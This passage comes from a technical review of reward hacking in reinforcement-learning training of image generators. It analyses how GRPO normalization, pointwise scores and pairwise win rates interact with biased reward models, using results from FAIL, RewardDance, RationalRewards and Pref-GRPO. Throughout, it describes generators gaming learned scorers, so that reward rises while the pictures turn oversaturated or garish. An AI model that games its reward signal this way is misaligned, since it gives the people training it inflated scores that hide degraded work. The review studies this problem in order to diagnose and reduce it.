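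A second benchmark supports the good result for ORM, but a third, EvalAlign, does not. EvalAlign measures how faithfully pictures reflect reality, and the ORM-trained models scored slightly lower on it than the untrained ones (0.756 against 0.764 at 1B, and 0.861 against 0.869 at 7B). The HPS-trained models scored lower still at 7B.

We can't credit ORM's results only to its being a vision-language model, because it also measures something different from HPS. HPS estimates which picture people would prefer, while ORM checks the picture against the prompt. A cleaner experiment would train Janus-Pro on a vision-language model of human preference, but Hong and colleagues used UnifiedReward only to evaluate pictures, not for training.

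### Can the reward models detect the damage?

A reward model can only discourage a defect if the defect lowers its score. Hong and colleagues tested this with their 202 pairs of clean and defective pictures. A scorer earned one point for rating the clean picture higher, half a point for a tie and nothing for rating the defective one higher, so its accuracy was

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{N_{\text{right}} + \tfrac{1}{2}N_{\text{tied}}}{202}$$

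Guessing would give 0.50 on average. The results for six of the scorers were:

| Scorer | Built on | Right | Tied | Wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | BLIP | 133 | 7 | 62 | 0.68 |
| UnifiedReward | Vision-language model | 86 | 92 | 24 | 0.65 |
| ORM | Vision-language model | 39 | 149 | 14 | 0.56 |
| HPS | CLIP | 108 | 0 | 94 | 0.53 |
| DeQA | Vision-language model | 104 | 0 | 98 | 0.51 |
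| LAION aesthetic predictor | CLIP | 84 | 0 | 118 | 0.42 |

The vision-language models were not consistently more accurate than the other scorers. ImageReward, an older scorer built on BLIP, did best of the six, while DeQA, a vision-language model, did no better than guessing. With 202 pairs, an accuracy of 0.68 has a margin of error of about six percentage points, so the test can't show whether ImageReward is more accurate than UnifiedReward.

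However, ties make the two scorers quite different in practice. UnifiedReward gave both pictures the same score in 46% of the pairs. When its scores differed, it was right in 86 of 110 cases (78%), while ImageReward was right in 133 of 195 (68%).

If a clean picture and a defective one in the same group get the same reward, they have the same advantage, so GRPO reinforces or discourages them equally. Rewarding the defective picture more is worse, because training then makes it more likely relative to the clean one.

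Defects can still spread when a reward model gives the same score to images with and without them. Suppose the model gives higher scores to people in dynamic poses, and the generator often adds an extra arm when it draws those poses. If the extra arm doesn't affect the score, every update in favour of dynamic poses also makes extra arms more common.

A written score can take only a limited number of values, which is part of the problem. A model that rates images from 1 to 5 in half-point steps has only nine possible scores, so it will often give the same score to two images that differ slightly. Asking for more decimal places would help only if the model had detected the difference.

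ORM scores with probabilities but tied even more often, so a coarse scale isn't the only cause of ties. In Hong and colleagues' printed examples, its scores tend to be at the ends of the scale. It gave 1.0 to both pictures of rubber-soled shoes and a wooden chair, and 0.0 to both pictures of a bird above a pair of scissors. ORM's task is to judge whether the picture matches the prompt, and a picture of a misshapen chair can still match a prompt that asks for a chair. For a handbag to the left of a toaster, it gave the clean picture 0.60 and the defective one 1.0.

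### Oversaturation under HPSv3

Oversaturation occurs with vision-language scorers as well as CLIP-based ones. In *FAIL*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) optimized FLUX.1-dev on HPSv3, the vision-language successor to HPSv2, and found severe oversaturation and unnatural fine-grained patterns in the pictures. HPSv2 and HPSv3 are built on different kinds of model, but both were trained on people's choices between pairs of pictures. The bias toward strong colours could therefore plausibly come from the preference data or from the way scorers generalize from it to extreme images, though one experiment can't establish the cause.

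The experiment used two training methods. The first, which the FAIL researchers call Reward Gradient, passes information about the score back through HPSv3 into the generator, as DRaFT did in the experiments by Clark and colleagues. The second, Flow Policy Optimization (FPO), is a reinforcement learning method that uses only the score. HPSv3 stayed frozen in both. The researchers also report results for FLUX.1-dev after ordinary fine-tuning on 13,000 pictures from Google's Gemini 3 Pro Image, the stage from which their own training normally began:

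| Model | UniGenBench | DPG-Bench | HPSv3 | UnifiedReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev | 51.84 | 76.74 | 8.71 | 3.297 |
| After fine-tuning on Gemini pictures | 58.22 | 80.34 | 9.28 | 3.306 |
| HPSv3, Reward Gradient | 58.50 | 82.15 | 12.21 | 3.425 |
| HPSv3, FPO | 61.27 | 84.11 | 12.56 | 3.450 |
| FAIL, gradient version | 62.17 | 84.14 | 10.82 | 3.394 |

DPG-Bench also tests prompt fidelity, using 1,065 prompts. The UniGenBench scores here are not comparable with those of Wang and colleagues, because an open Qwen model judged the images instead of Gemini, and the generator made smaller images with different settings.

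Compared with the fine-tuned model, prompt fidelity under Reward Gradient held steady on UniGenBench and rose on DPG-Bench. The damage was to the appearance of the pictures, as in the UnifiedReward run. FAIL describes the Reward Gradient run as reward hacking in which prompt fidelity degraded significantly, but fidelity was significantly lower only in comparison with the paper's own method, in the last row, which trains the generator to imitate the Gemini pictures.

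UnifiedReward did not detect this damage. The HPSv3-optimized model scored 3.425 on it, higher than the fine-tuned model and higher than the FAIL model, whose pictures didn't have the same artifacts. A developer who trained with one vision-language reward model and evaluated with another would have seen both scores rise.

### Does access to gradients make hacking easier?

FAIL, citing earlier work, says that gradient optimization is easily hacked, and there is good reason to expect this. Reinforcement learning gets one number for each finished picture, while the gradient of the score gives a direction for each of the 786,432 colour values in a 512 × 512 picture. If a faint pattern across the whole picture raises the score, the gradient shows how to add it. Reinforcement learning, which relies on random variation between pictures, would find the same pattern much more slowly.

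The fine-grained patterns under HPSv3 fit this explanation. *Large-scale Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models* (2024) had already reported that Reward Feedback Learning (ReFL), a gradient method, quickly raised ImageReward scores but filled pictures with excessive detail and high-frequency noise. ImageReward is not a vision-language reward model in the sense used here, so the same symptom has appeared under gradient training with two different kinds of scorer.

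The comparison between Reward Gradient and FPO is weaker evidence than it looks. FPO reached a higher HPSv3 score with better prompt fidelity, so harder optimization alone doesn't explain the difference. But the researchers' policy-gradient algorithm includes a KL penalty that their gradient algorithm lacks. If the FPO baseline kept that penalty, the penalty may account for some of the difference. The visual comparison also includes images from Reward Gradient but none from FPO alone, so it doesn't show whether FPO avoided the oversaturation.

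Another experiment by the same researchers supports the opposite conclusion. They trained their own reward model, based on the vision-language model Qwen3-VL-2B, to prefer Gemini's pictures to FLUX's for the same prompts. They then froze it and optimized the generator against it, using reinforcement learning in one version and gradients in the other. The reward rose during training, but after 50 steps the reinforcement learning version scored below the fine-tuned model on all four measures, with 55.81 on UniGenBench and 8.03 on HPSv3. The gradient version was still better than the fine-tuned model at that point, with 59.76 and 10.18, but by step 400 it had also lost its gains, falling to 57.97 and 8.90.

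Reinforcement learning therefore failed first here. The researchers blame the reward model, which they consider too weak after training on only 13,000 examples. Its training task may also have been poor, because a model can tell Gemini's pictures from FLUX's using a feature that has nothing to do with quality. Gradient access probably makes an existing weakness easier to exploit, but a bad enough reward model fails even without it.

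A frozen reward model has the further disadvantage that it stays the same while the generator keeps changing during training, which the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes as an asymmetry. In FAIL, a second network continually learns to distinguish the generator's current pictures from the Gemini examples. When the researchers added this signal to Reward Gradient, the oversaturation and fine-grained patterns largely went away, and the HPSv3 score still rose from 12.21 to 12.94. HPSv3 therefore also gives very high scores to natural-looking pictures, even though the generator trained on it alone produced garish ones.

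### Larger reward models

A more optimistic claim comes from ByteDance. Wu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *RewardDance*, argue that larger reward models resist hacking, and that this works best when the model gives its judgment as a word instead of through an added regression head. They built reward models with 1, 2, 4, 8 and 26 billion parameters from InternVL, a family of vision-language models. The reward model receives a prompt, two images and instructions on what to judge, and the reward is the probability that it answers "yes" when asked whether the new image is better:

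$$r = P(\text{yes} \mid x_{\text{ref}}, x_{\text{new}}, c, i)$$

Here $x_{\text{ref}}$ is a reference image and $i$ denotes the instructions. Before reinforcement learning begins, the generator produces up to 16 candidate references for each prompt, and the reward model picks the best by comparing them in pairs. Each new image is therefore compared with a fixed reference rather than with the other images in its group. Training uses ReFL rather than GRPO, so the reward model's gradients are available for updating the generator.

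Prompt fidelity improved with this training. People checked whether pictures for 240 prompts contained the elements the prompts described. FLUX.1-dev's score rose from 67.0 to 70.7 with the 1B reward model and to 73.6 with the 26B one. The score of ByteDance's own Seedream 3.0 rose from 74.1 to 74.9 with the smallest reward model and to 84.8 with the largest. ReFL uses the reward model's gradient, so these runs also show that gradient access does not have to ruin prompt fidelity.

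Some of the benefit came from the reward design rather than model size. With an 8B reward model on FLUX.1-dev, a pointwise regression head gave 70.8, a pointwise "yes" probability gave 71.6, and a comparison with a reference image gave 73.0. On Seedream, the three results were closer, at 80.7, 81.0 and 81.6. The smaller differences mean little on a test of 240 prompts.

RewardDance's evidence that it resists hacking is mainly the variance of the reward during training. The spread of rewards almost vanished late in training with the 1B and 2B models, which the paper interprets as a sign that the generator had collapsed into uniform, high-scoring pictures, but stayed wide with the 26B model. The spread was also wider with a 2B model that answers "yes" than with one that has a regression head. The paper concludes that its approach resolves the persistent problem of reward hacking.

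Reward variance is an indirect measure of what they want to know. It mixes differences between pictures for the same prompt with differences between prompts:

$$\text{Var}(R) = \mathbb{E}_c\big[\text{Var}(R \mid c)\big] + \text{Var}_c\big(\mathbb{E}[R \mid c]\big)$$

Suppose a generator always makes the same picture for each prompt, and the pictures for two prompts earn rewards of 0.2 and 0.8. The first term is zero because there is no variety within a prompt, but the second gives a standard deviation of 0.3. Rewards can therefore vary widely even when the generator has lost all diversity for each prompt.

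Low variance is ambiguous too. A probability lies between 0 and 1, so its variance can be at most $m(1-m)$, where $m$ is its average. Once a small reward model answers "yes" to almost everything and $m$ reaches 0.98, the standard deviation can't be more than 0.14, however different the pictures are. Low variance would then show that the reward model had stopped distinguishing between pictures, which is a problem for training, but not that the pictures had become alike. It is also hard to compare this variance with a regression head's, because a regression score has no such upper limit and the two variances are on different scales.

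The human ratings don't fill this gap because they measure only whether the picture shows what the prompt describes, so a dark or oversaturated picture could receive full marks. The developers leave aesthetic quality to future work. Their results support the view that larger reward models give better prompt fidelity, but testing the claim about hacking requires measuring diversity and appearance directly.

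### Writing a critique before the score

*RationalRewards* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) proposes a different defence, a reward model with 8 billion parameters that writes a critique of the picture before scoring it. For text-to-image generation, the critique covers faithfulness to the prompt, physical and visual quality, and the rendering of any text, each with its own score from 1 to 4. The scores are pointwise because the model judges one picture at a time when it supplies rewards.

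To train it, the developers needed critiques, but the available data recorded only which of two pictures people preferred. They gave a larger model, Qwen3-VL-32B, both pictures and the human choice, and had it write a critique explaining the choice. They checked each critique by hiding the human choice and testing whether the larger model could recover it from the critique and the pictures. About 72% of the critiques passed. The smaller model learned to write such critiques without seeing the human choice, first for pairs and then for single pictures.

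Recent training runs on Qwen-Image, a much stronger generator than FLUX.1-dev on UniGenBench, show that better generators are still vulnerable to reward hacking. RationalRewards reports that when Qwen-Image was trained on reward models that return only a score, the reward kept growing while the pictures visibly degenerated. With the paper's own reward model, the reward grew steadily and the pictures did not degenerate. According to the paper, having to give reasons on each point makes it harder for a reward model to award a high score without visible evidence.

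This explanation is plausible, but the comparison doesn't establish it. The reward model differs from the alternatives in its training data and underlying model as well as in the critique, and any of these could have helped. Reinforcement learning also still acts on the scores that result from the critique, so the generator doesn't have to satisfy the critique itself. If the reward model scores exaggerated lighting as high visual quality, it can write a fluent justification for that error. The evidence for lasting image quality consists largely of reward curves and sample pictures chosen by the method's developers.

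They also compared their model with Qwen3-VL-32B, the general-purpose vision-language model that wrote the explanations, by using it as a judge. They report that such judges give unstable scores, so two pictures of similar quality can receive markedly different ratings when scored separately. These random errors partly cancel over thousands of updates and mainly make training slower and less stable, whereas a bias, such as a preference for dark pictures, accumulates. Stable scores are useful for training, but a reward model that gives them can still be biased.

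The comparison also shows that a reward model's score on a static test can be a poor guide to its value in training. On the text-to-image part of Multimodal Reward Bench 2, a benchmark of human preferences, RationalRewards agreed with people 64.2% of the time and Qwen3-VL-32B 64.1%. Yet the developers found that RationalRewards gave better results as a reward on every generator they tested. Similarly, in RewardDance, the 4B reward model was less accurate than the 2B one on held-out preferences of the kind used in training (65.4% against 69.4%), but Seedream's prompt fidelity was higher with the 4B model (79.5 against 75.3).

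## Why do pointwise scores turn small differences into large updates?

GRPO converts a reward model's scores into advantages before the generator trains on them, and Wang and colleagues argue that this conversion makes the reward model's errors worse. Pointwise scores for similar images are often very close. GRPO turns the small gaps into large advantages, so the generator trains on differences that may mean nothing. Wang and colleagues call this an illusory advantage and describe it as a root cause of reward hacking. Their arithmetic is mostly right, but it supports a narrower claim than that.

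### From close scores to large advantages

The images in a group share a prompt and, in these experiments, the same starting noise, so many probably look alike and get similar scores. Wang and colleagues report tightly clustered scores for both HPSv2 and UnifiedReward. *Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the same pattern for plain CLIP scores and for HPS-v2.1, a later version of HPSv2, but gives examples without measuring how common it is.

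Close scores have a small standard deviation, $\sigma$, and GRPO divides by it. The advantage is $\hat{A}_i = \Delta r_i/\sigma$, where $\Delta r_i$ is the image's reward minus the group mean $\bar{R}$. Suppose a reward model gives the four images in one group almost the same score, and gives the four images in another group very different scores:

| | Close group | Wide group |
|---|---|---|
| Scores | 0.281, 0.282, 0.283, 0.284 | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 |
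| Mean | 0.2825 | 0.25 |
| Standard deviation | 0.00112 | 0.112 |
| Advantages | −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 | −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 |

The best image beats the worst by 0.003 in the close group and by 0.3 in the wide one, yet training reinforces the two winners equally. Sun and colleagues make the same point with CLIP scores of 0.36 to 0.39 and 0.366 to 0.369. It holds for any group, because multiplying every score by a positive number $a$ and adding a number $b$ leaves the advantages unchanged:

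$$\frac{(aR_i + b) - (a\bar{R} + b)}{a\sigma} = \frac{R_i - \bar{R}}{\sigma}$$

Subtracting the mean removes information about how good the group was overall, and dividing by the standard deviation removes information about how much its images' scores differed. The normalized scores preserve the order of the images and the relative size of the gaps between them.

To show what this does to training, Wang and colleagues leave out clipping and the KL penalty and look at the gradient, which determines how an update changes the network. For one group, with $T$ denoising steps per image, it is

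$$g = \frac{1}{GT}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\sum_{t} \nabla_\theta\, \rho_t^i(\theta)\,\hat{A}_i = \frac{1}{\sigma}\cdot\frac{1}{GT}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\sum_{t} \nabla_\theta\, \rho_t^i(\theta)\,\Delta r_i$$

The factor $1/\sigma$ is about 894 for the group with close scores and 8.9 for the group with widely spread scores. Wang and colleagues conclude that the gradient's size is proportional to $1/\sigma$, so nearly tied scores produce excessive updates.

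That conclusion doesn't follow, because the expression after $1/\sigma$ also changes from group to group. Every $\Delta r_i$ in the close group is 100 times smaller than its counterpart in the wide group, which exactly cancels the 100-times-larger $1/\sigma$.

### Near-ties get equal weight

The total size of the advantages in a group doesn't depend on the scores at all. Squaring the advantages and adding them up gives

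$$\sum_{i=1}^{G}\hat{A}_i^2 = \frac{\sum_i (R_i - \bar{R})^2}{\sigma^2} = \frac{G\sigma^2}{\sigma^2} = G$$

if $\sigma$ is the population standard deviation, which divides by $G$. The sample version divides by $G-1$ and gives a total of $G-1$. In the four-image example, the squares are 1.8, 0.2, 0.2 and 1.8, which add up to 4.

So dividing by $\sigma$ inflates a near-tied group's advantages relative to its score differences, but doesn't make them larger than those of other groups. The near-tied group gets the same weight as the others, when it should probably get little. If GRPO only subtracted the mean, the advantages would be at most 0.0015 in size in the close group and at most 0.15 in the wide group, and the wide group would have 100 times as much influence on the generator.

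The exception is a group in which every image gets the same score. The numerator and $\sigma$ are then both zero, and implementations usually add a small constant $\varepsilon$ to $\sigma$ to avoid dividing by zero, so the group has no effect. But if a reward model gives seven images 3.0 and the eighth 3.5, the eighth gets an advantage of $\sqrt{7} \approx 2.65$, the highest possible in a group of eight, and the others get −0.38. The result would be the same with a gap of 0.001. If a reward model often gives tied scores, as UnifiedReward did in Hong and colleagues' test, one image's different score can therefore determine the whole update.

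The constant total also weakens Wang and colleagues' main supporting observation. They found that HPSv2's scores varied less within a group than UnifiedReward's, and that the HPSv2 run collapsed sooner. They call this consistent with their account, in which a smaller spread means stronger amplification.

The spread of the raw scores depends on their units. Multiplying every HPSv2 score by 100 would make the spread 100 times larger but leave every advantage unchanged, so the generator would train the same way and collapse at the same step. A small spread matters only relative to something else, such as the size of the scoring errors, which Wang and colleagues did not measure. HPSv2 may have had a stronger bias, or one that was easier for the generator to exploit. The two reward models also differ in architecture, training data and scoring method, so the order in which they failed is weak evidence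 about the role of the standard deviation.

### How much of an advantage is noise?

Equal weighting is harmful if scores are less reliable in near-tied groups. This is plausible because when images barely differ in quality, a larger share of the difference in their scores may come from the reward model's errors. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) give this idea a simple mathematical form in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*. They studied language models, but GRPO normalizes rewards in the same way for text and images.

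They treat each reward as the output's true value plus random noise. In the notation used earlier for reward errors, this is $R = Q + e$, with $e$ purely random. If the noise is unrelated to quality, the variances add up:

$$\sigma^2 \approx \text{Var}(Q) + \text{Var}(e)$$

Normalization brings the total to one in every group, regardless of how much of it is quality and how much is noise. Suppose the true quality of the images in a group has a standard deviation of 0.001 and the noise has one of 0.003. The share of the advantage variance that comes from noise is

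$$\frac{0.003^2}{0.001^2 + 0.003^2} = \frac{9}{10}$$

If true quality and scoring noise both follow normal distributions, the scores would rank a random pair of images correctly only about 60% of the time. In a group where true quality has a standard deviation of 0.1, the same noise would make up less than 0.1% of the variance in scores.

Dividing by $\sigma$ does harm because it gives both kinds of group the same weight. In a batch with equal numbers of each, noise accounts for about 45% of the total variance of the normalized advantages. If GRPO subtracted the mean but didn't divide by $\sigma$, that share would be about 0.2%, because the groups with large real differences would contribute almost all of the variance. According to Li and colleagues, normalization helps when rewards are reliable and hurts when they are noisy and tightly clustered.

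### Why bias matters more than noise

Because random errors partly cancel over many prompts, they don't explain why pictures turn garish or dark. A bias towards saturated colours pushes in the same direction every time. To include it, the error can be split into two parts:

$$R(x,c) = Q(x,c) + b(x) + n(x,c)$$

Here $b$ is an error linked to a feature such as saturation, and $n$ is everything that behaves like random noise. A group's pull towards more saturated pictures depends on whether its more saturated images get higher advantages. If $s_i$ is the saturation of image $i$, with mean $\bar{s}$ and standard deviation $\sigma_s$ in the group, the average product is

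$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\hat{A}_i\cdot\frac{s_i-\bar{s}}{\sigma_s} = \text{corr}(R, s)$$

This is the ordinary correlation between reward and saturation. Without division by $\sigma$, it would be $\sigma \cdot \text{corr}(R,s)$. Standard GRPO divides by $\sigma$, so the pull depends on how closely the scores follow saturation, but not on how many points saturation adds. Inflated differences can therefore lead to reward hacking, because a bias of a thousandth of a point can pull as hard as a bias of a tenth of a point if the other differences in the group are small enough.

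Suppose quality and bias each have a standard deviation of 0.001 within a group, the noise still has a standard deviation of 0.003, and the three are unrelated. The total standard deviation is then about 0.0033, and the correlation between reward and saturation is about 0.3. In a single group of eight, the measured correlation varies by chance by about ±0.35, so noise can easily hide the bias. Over 100 groups, the correlations add up to about 30, while the random variation in that sum is only about 3.5 because it grows with the square root of the number of groups.

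Quality has the same correlation with the reward in this example, so the pictures would also get better at first. Later, if the images in a typical group are about equally good, training pushes only weakly towards quality but keeps pushing towards saturation as long as the images differ in colour. Wang and colleagues likewise describe training on pointwise scores as effective early and prone to reward hacking later.

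Noise and bias are harder to separate in practice than in these formulas. HPSv2 is deterministic, so the same image and prompt always get the same score. An error that looks like noise across a small sample of pictures may come from a particular texture or camera angle that the scorer overrates. If the generator can reproduce that feature, it can learn to do so. A harmful error is better defined as one that depends on something the generator can control and repeat across many prompts.

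### The spread also shrinks during training

The difference between normalized and unnormalized training should grow over time. *Anchoring Values in Temporal and Group Dimensions for Flow Matching Model Alignment* (Shao, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) shows that the standard deviation of rewards fell during training as the generator improved. We would expect this if the pictures in a group become more alike.

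Without division by $\sigma$, updates would shrink as $\sigma$ fell. If $\sigma$ dropped from 0.01 to 0.001 while the correlation between reward and saturation stayed at 0.3, each group's pull towards saturation would be a tenth as strong. With standard normalization, the pull stays the same, so the generator keeps moving just as fast for ever smaller gains in score.

Shao and colleagues do the same arithmetic as Wang and colleagues for a group whose scores have a standard deviation of 0.0008, where a gap of 0.001 between two scores becomes a gap of 1.25 between their advantages. They say that this creates an illusory advantage and drives reward hacking, but they don't test the link to hacking separately.

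They also warn that late in training the advantages collapse to zero as the reward variance disappears, which leaves the generator with nothing to learn from. Small variances can still inflate the advantages before that point. The advantages keep their full total size while $\sigma$ shrinks, and fade only when the scores are exactly tied or $\sigma$ becomes about as small as the constant $\varepsilon$. Until then, a developer who tracked only the average size of the advantages would see almost no change, even if the score differences behind them had shrunk a hundredfold.

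### What do the formal results prove?

Sun and colleagues offer the most formal version of the argument. They compare the normalized advantage with the true advantage, meaning how much better an image is than the generator's average for that prompt. In simplified notation, their result is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\hat{A}\big] \approx \frac{G-1}{G}\cdot\frac{A_{\text{true}}}{\sigma+\varepsilon}$$

The factor $(G-1)/G$ is harmless because it is the same for every prompt (7/8 when $G$ is 8). It appears because the mean that GRPO subtracts includes each image's own reward. The factor $1/(\sigma+\varepsilon)$ differs from prompt to prompt and is largest where the scores are closest together. Sun and colleagues therefore call the normalized advantage a biased estimator, in the statistical sense that its average differs from the true value.

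The proof approximates each group's standard deviation with its expected value. Sun and colleagues defend this by showing that, for normally distributed rewards, the standard deviation of eight scores is on average only 3.5% too low. But the standard deviation also varies by about 26% from one group of eight to the next, and it depends on the same scores as the numerator, so the expected ratio isn't the ratio of the expected values. The formula is best treated as a rough guide for small groups. The main point doesn't depend on the formula, since the four-image example is exact.

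The paper also says that the factor can greatly overestimate the advantage, but this too depends on the reward's units. If the reward had a standard deviation of 5, the factor would underestimate the advantage. The relative weight of different prompts, however, does not depend on the units.

A second result describes the best small update when GRPO subtracts the mean but doesn't divide by $\sigma$. Sun and colleagues look for the change in each image's probability that raises the expected reward the most, with a penalty for moving away from the current generator. The solution is

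$$\delta\pi(x) = \eta\,\pi_0(x)\,\big(R(x,c) - \bar{R}\big)$$

where $\pi_0$ is the current probability, $\eta$ is the step size and $\bar{R}$ is now the generator's average reward for the prompt. An image with twice the advantage gets twice the relative change in probability. For a small step, the KL divergence from the current generator, which measures how far its output distribution moves, is approximately

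$$D_{\text{KL}} \approx \frac{1}{2}\sum_x \frac{\delta\pi(x)^2}{\pi_0(x)} = \frac{\eta^2\sigma^2}{2}$$

If the advantages are divided by $\sigma$, this becomes $\eta^2/2$, which doesn't depend on $\sigma$, so the generator moves equally far for every prompt, no matter how little the scores differ. The expected gain in reward from a normalized step is $\eta\sigma$, so the close group in the four-image example would gain a hundredth as much reward as the wide group for the same amount of movement.

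This is a good reason to be wary of normalization, because a reward model's scores become less reliable as the generator's images become less like those the reward model was trained on. But the calculation treats each prompt separately, whereas a real generator uses the same weights for all prompts, so updates from different groups can cancel or reinforce one another.

Normalization has benefits too. Sun and colleagues note that, without it, update size depends on the scale of the reward, so large rewards can make training unstable and small ones can make it very slow. With HPSv2-like scores that differ by a few thousandths, unnormalized advantages would be hundreds of times smaller than normalized ones. Close scores may also reflect real differences that the reward model scores on a narrow scale, and dividing by $\sigma$ then recovers a useful signal. The standard deviation alone can't show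 whether the differences within a group are real or mostly noise.

### A direct test in language models

Li and colleagues tested the effect of normalization by removing it and leaving the rest of the training unchanged. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an 8-billion-parameter language model, on 10,000 prompts from real conversations, with eight responses per prompt. A learned reward model of the Bradley–Terry kind scored the responses. GPT-4o judged quality on two benchmarks, AlpacaEval 2.0 and the creative-writing part of ArenaHard v2.0. A third benchmark, NoveltyBench, counted how many of a model's responses to the same prompt were distinct in meaning:

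| Model | AlpacaEval win rate | ArenaHard, creative writing | Distinct responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 31.9% | 7.1% | 5.28 |
| GRPO | 48.7% | 61.1% | 2.08 |
| GRPO without division by $\sigma$ | 52.6% | 68.1% | 2.28 |

Removing the division improved quality on both benchmarks. The ArenaHard score rose by about 7 points, with margins of error of roughly 3 to 4 points on each score. Li and colleagues found similar improvements in AlpacaEval scores and diversity when they removed normalization from two variants of GRPO that also reward diversity. However, one variant's ArenaHard score fell by 0.9 points.

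They also trained models on mathematics problems, where an automatic check gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. Normalization made little difference there, which fits their account because the reward has almost no noise to amplify.

The results support the idea that normalization does harm when learned reward scores are noisy. They don't show that it causes reward hacking, because the experiment compared final quality and diversity without testing whether the reward kept rising while quality fell. The diversity figures also suggest that normalization wasn't the main reason diversity fell. GRPO reduced the number of distinct responses by 3.20, and removing the division restored only 0.20, or about 6% of the loss.

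### Is normalization a cause of hacking or an accelerant?

Dividing by $\sigma$ can lead to reward hacking only if the reward model already has some error. Within a group, the division never changes which image has the highest advantage or whether an advantage is positive or negative. If the reward measured quality perfectly, groups with nearly tied scores would push the generator towards tiny but real improvements. This might waste effort and reduce diversity, but the reward couldn't rise while quality fell.

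Hacking also occurs without normalization, as it did in the gradient-based runs on HPSv2 (with DRaFT) and HPSv3 (in FAIL). Sun and colleagues' formula for the unnormalized update also suggests this, because an error that raises $R$ for saturated images still raises the probability of generating them.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge part of this when they write that shrinking or clipping the advantages would dampen the updates but not remove the generator's tendency to pursue unreliable increases in score. If so, the deeper problem is that the generator is maximizing a flawed score, and normalization affects how quickly the flaws take effect and on which prompts.

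The experiments with image generators don't show how large that effect is. Wang and colleagues replace the scores with win rates but still divide the win rates by their standard deviation. Shao and colleagues also keep the division, so neither method's results can show what it does. Sun and colleagues remove the per-prompt standard deviation, but their main experiments also change the shape of the advantages and divide by a standard deviation taken over the whole batch.

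A cleaner experiment would train the same generator on HPSv2 twice, once dividing by each group's own standard deviation and once by a fixed number chosen to keep the average update the same size. People would then compare pictures from the two runs at equal HPSv2 scores. If both sets were equally oversaturated and one run just took longer to reach those scores, normalization would be speeding up the reward hacking rather than causing it. If the run with the fixed divisor reached the same scores with natural colours, Wang and colleagues would have much better grounds for calling normalization a root cause.

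## What changes when images are compared in pairs?

Wang and colleagues' remedy, Pref-GRPO, rewards an image for how often it beats the others in its group instead of using a pointwise score. The generator, the clipped update and the division by the standard deviation stay the same. Pref-GRPO did better than every pointwise run in the paper, but most of the measured gain seems to come from the new reward model that makes the comparisons, not from using comparisons as the reward.

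### From comparisons to advantages

The generator first makes a group of $G$ images for a prompt. UnifiedReward-Think, which reasons in writing before it answers, then looks at the images two at a time and picks the better one. A group of eight contains 28 such pairs. The win rate of image $i$ is the share of its comparisons that it wins:

$$w_i = \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j\neq i} \mathbb{1}\big(x_0^i \succ x_0^j\big)$$

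The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the judge prefers image $i$ to image $j$, and 0 otherwise. Win rates range from 0 for an image that loses to all the others to 1 for an image that beats them all. GRPO then standardizes the win rates within the group to get advantages, as it would with scores.

We can apply this to the four nearly identical images from the earlier example, which scored 0.281 to 0.284. Suppose the pairwise judge ranks them in the same order as the scores:

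| Score | Advantage from score | Win rate | Advantage from win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.281 | −1.34 | 0 | −1.34 |
| 0.282 | −0.45 | 1/3 | −0.45 |
| 0.283 | 0.45 | 2/3 | 0.45 |
| 0.284 | 1.34 | 1 | 1.34 |

The advantages are identical, so the generator would receive the same update. This comparison and the win-rate calculations below follow from the definitions of the win rate and the advantage, and don't appear in Wang and colleagues' paper.

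Wang and colleagues count the larger variance of win rates as a benefit of their method, and say that it directly suppresses the inflation of small differences. In the example, the standard deviation rises more than 300-fold, from 0.00112 to 0.37, but the advantages don't change. The inflation now happens when the judge turns a tiny difference into a full win, which is earlier than with pointwise scores, where it happens when GRPO divides by a tiny standard deviation. The squared advantages still add up to $G$, so a group of near-identical images has as much weight as any other.

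Standard GRPO already compares each candidate's reward with those of the others in its group. *GRRM* (2026), a paper on machine translation, points out that training therefore depends on whether the reward model ranks the candidates correctly. Comparing images in pairs will help if it produces a better ranking.

### Outliers and margins

Win rates do change the update when scores are unevenly spaced. If the judge's choices put all $G$ images in one consistent order, the win rates are $0, \frac{1}{G-1}, \frac{2}{G-1}, \dots, 1$. Their mean is $\frac{1}{2}$ and their variance is $\frac{G+1}{12(G-1)}$, so the best image gets

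$$\hat{A}_{\text{best}} = \frac{1/2}{\sqrt{\frac{G+1}{12(G-1)}}} = \sqrt{\frac{3(G-1)}{G+1}}$$

With pairwise comparisons and $G = 8$, the images always get advantages of ±0.22, ±0.65, ±1.09 and ±1.53, whatever the real differences between them. With pointwise scores, a single outlier's advantage can reach $\sqrt{G-1}$, or about 2.65. The gap widens in larger groups. At $G = 16$, the largest possible advantage is 1.63 with pairwise comparisons and 3.87 with pointwise scores.

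This cap is useful when the outlier is a mistake. If a pointwise reward model greatly overrates one garish picture and gives the other seven nearly equal scores, the garish picture accounts for about 7/8 of the group's squared advantage and largely determines the update. Under win rates, its share falls to about 29%.

The cap is less useful when an outlying score reflects a real difference in quality. Suppose seven pictures of a dancer are about equally good and the eighth has three arms. Pointwise scores that reflect this would give the bad picture an advantage of −2.65 and each of the others about 0.38. With a consistent ranking, win rates give the bad picture only −1.53, and three of the seven good pictures also get negative advantages because they happen to rank in the lower half. *HumorGen* (2026), on training language models to write jokes, likewise argues that ranking discards the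 size of the gap between two scores, which carries information about how strong a preference is.

The cap also holds only if the judge separates the other images from one another. If one image beats all seven others, and those seven have equal win rates because they tie or beat each other in a circle, the winner's advantage goes back up to 2.65. How often this happens depends on the judge. If a judge writes a score for each image and often gives two images the same number, those images will still tie when the scores are converted into win rates.

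Wang and colleagues also say that win rates make training less sensitive to small biases in the reward model. This holds if the images clearly differ in quality. A slight preference for dark pictures won't let a bad picture beat a much better one, so it doesn't affect the win rates. But if eight pictures are equally good, the same preference lets the darkest one win every comparison and get the full advantage of 1.53. The illusory-advantage argument is about groups of near-identical images, and in those groups win rates don't protect against a consistent bias.

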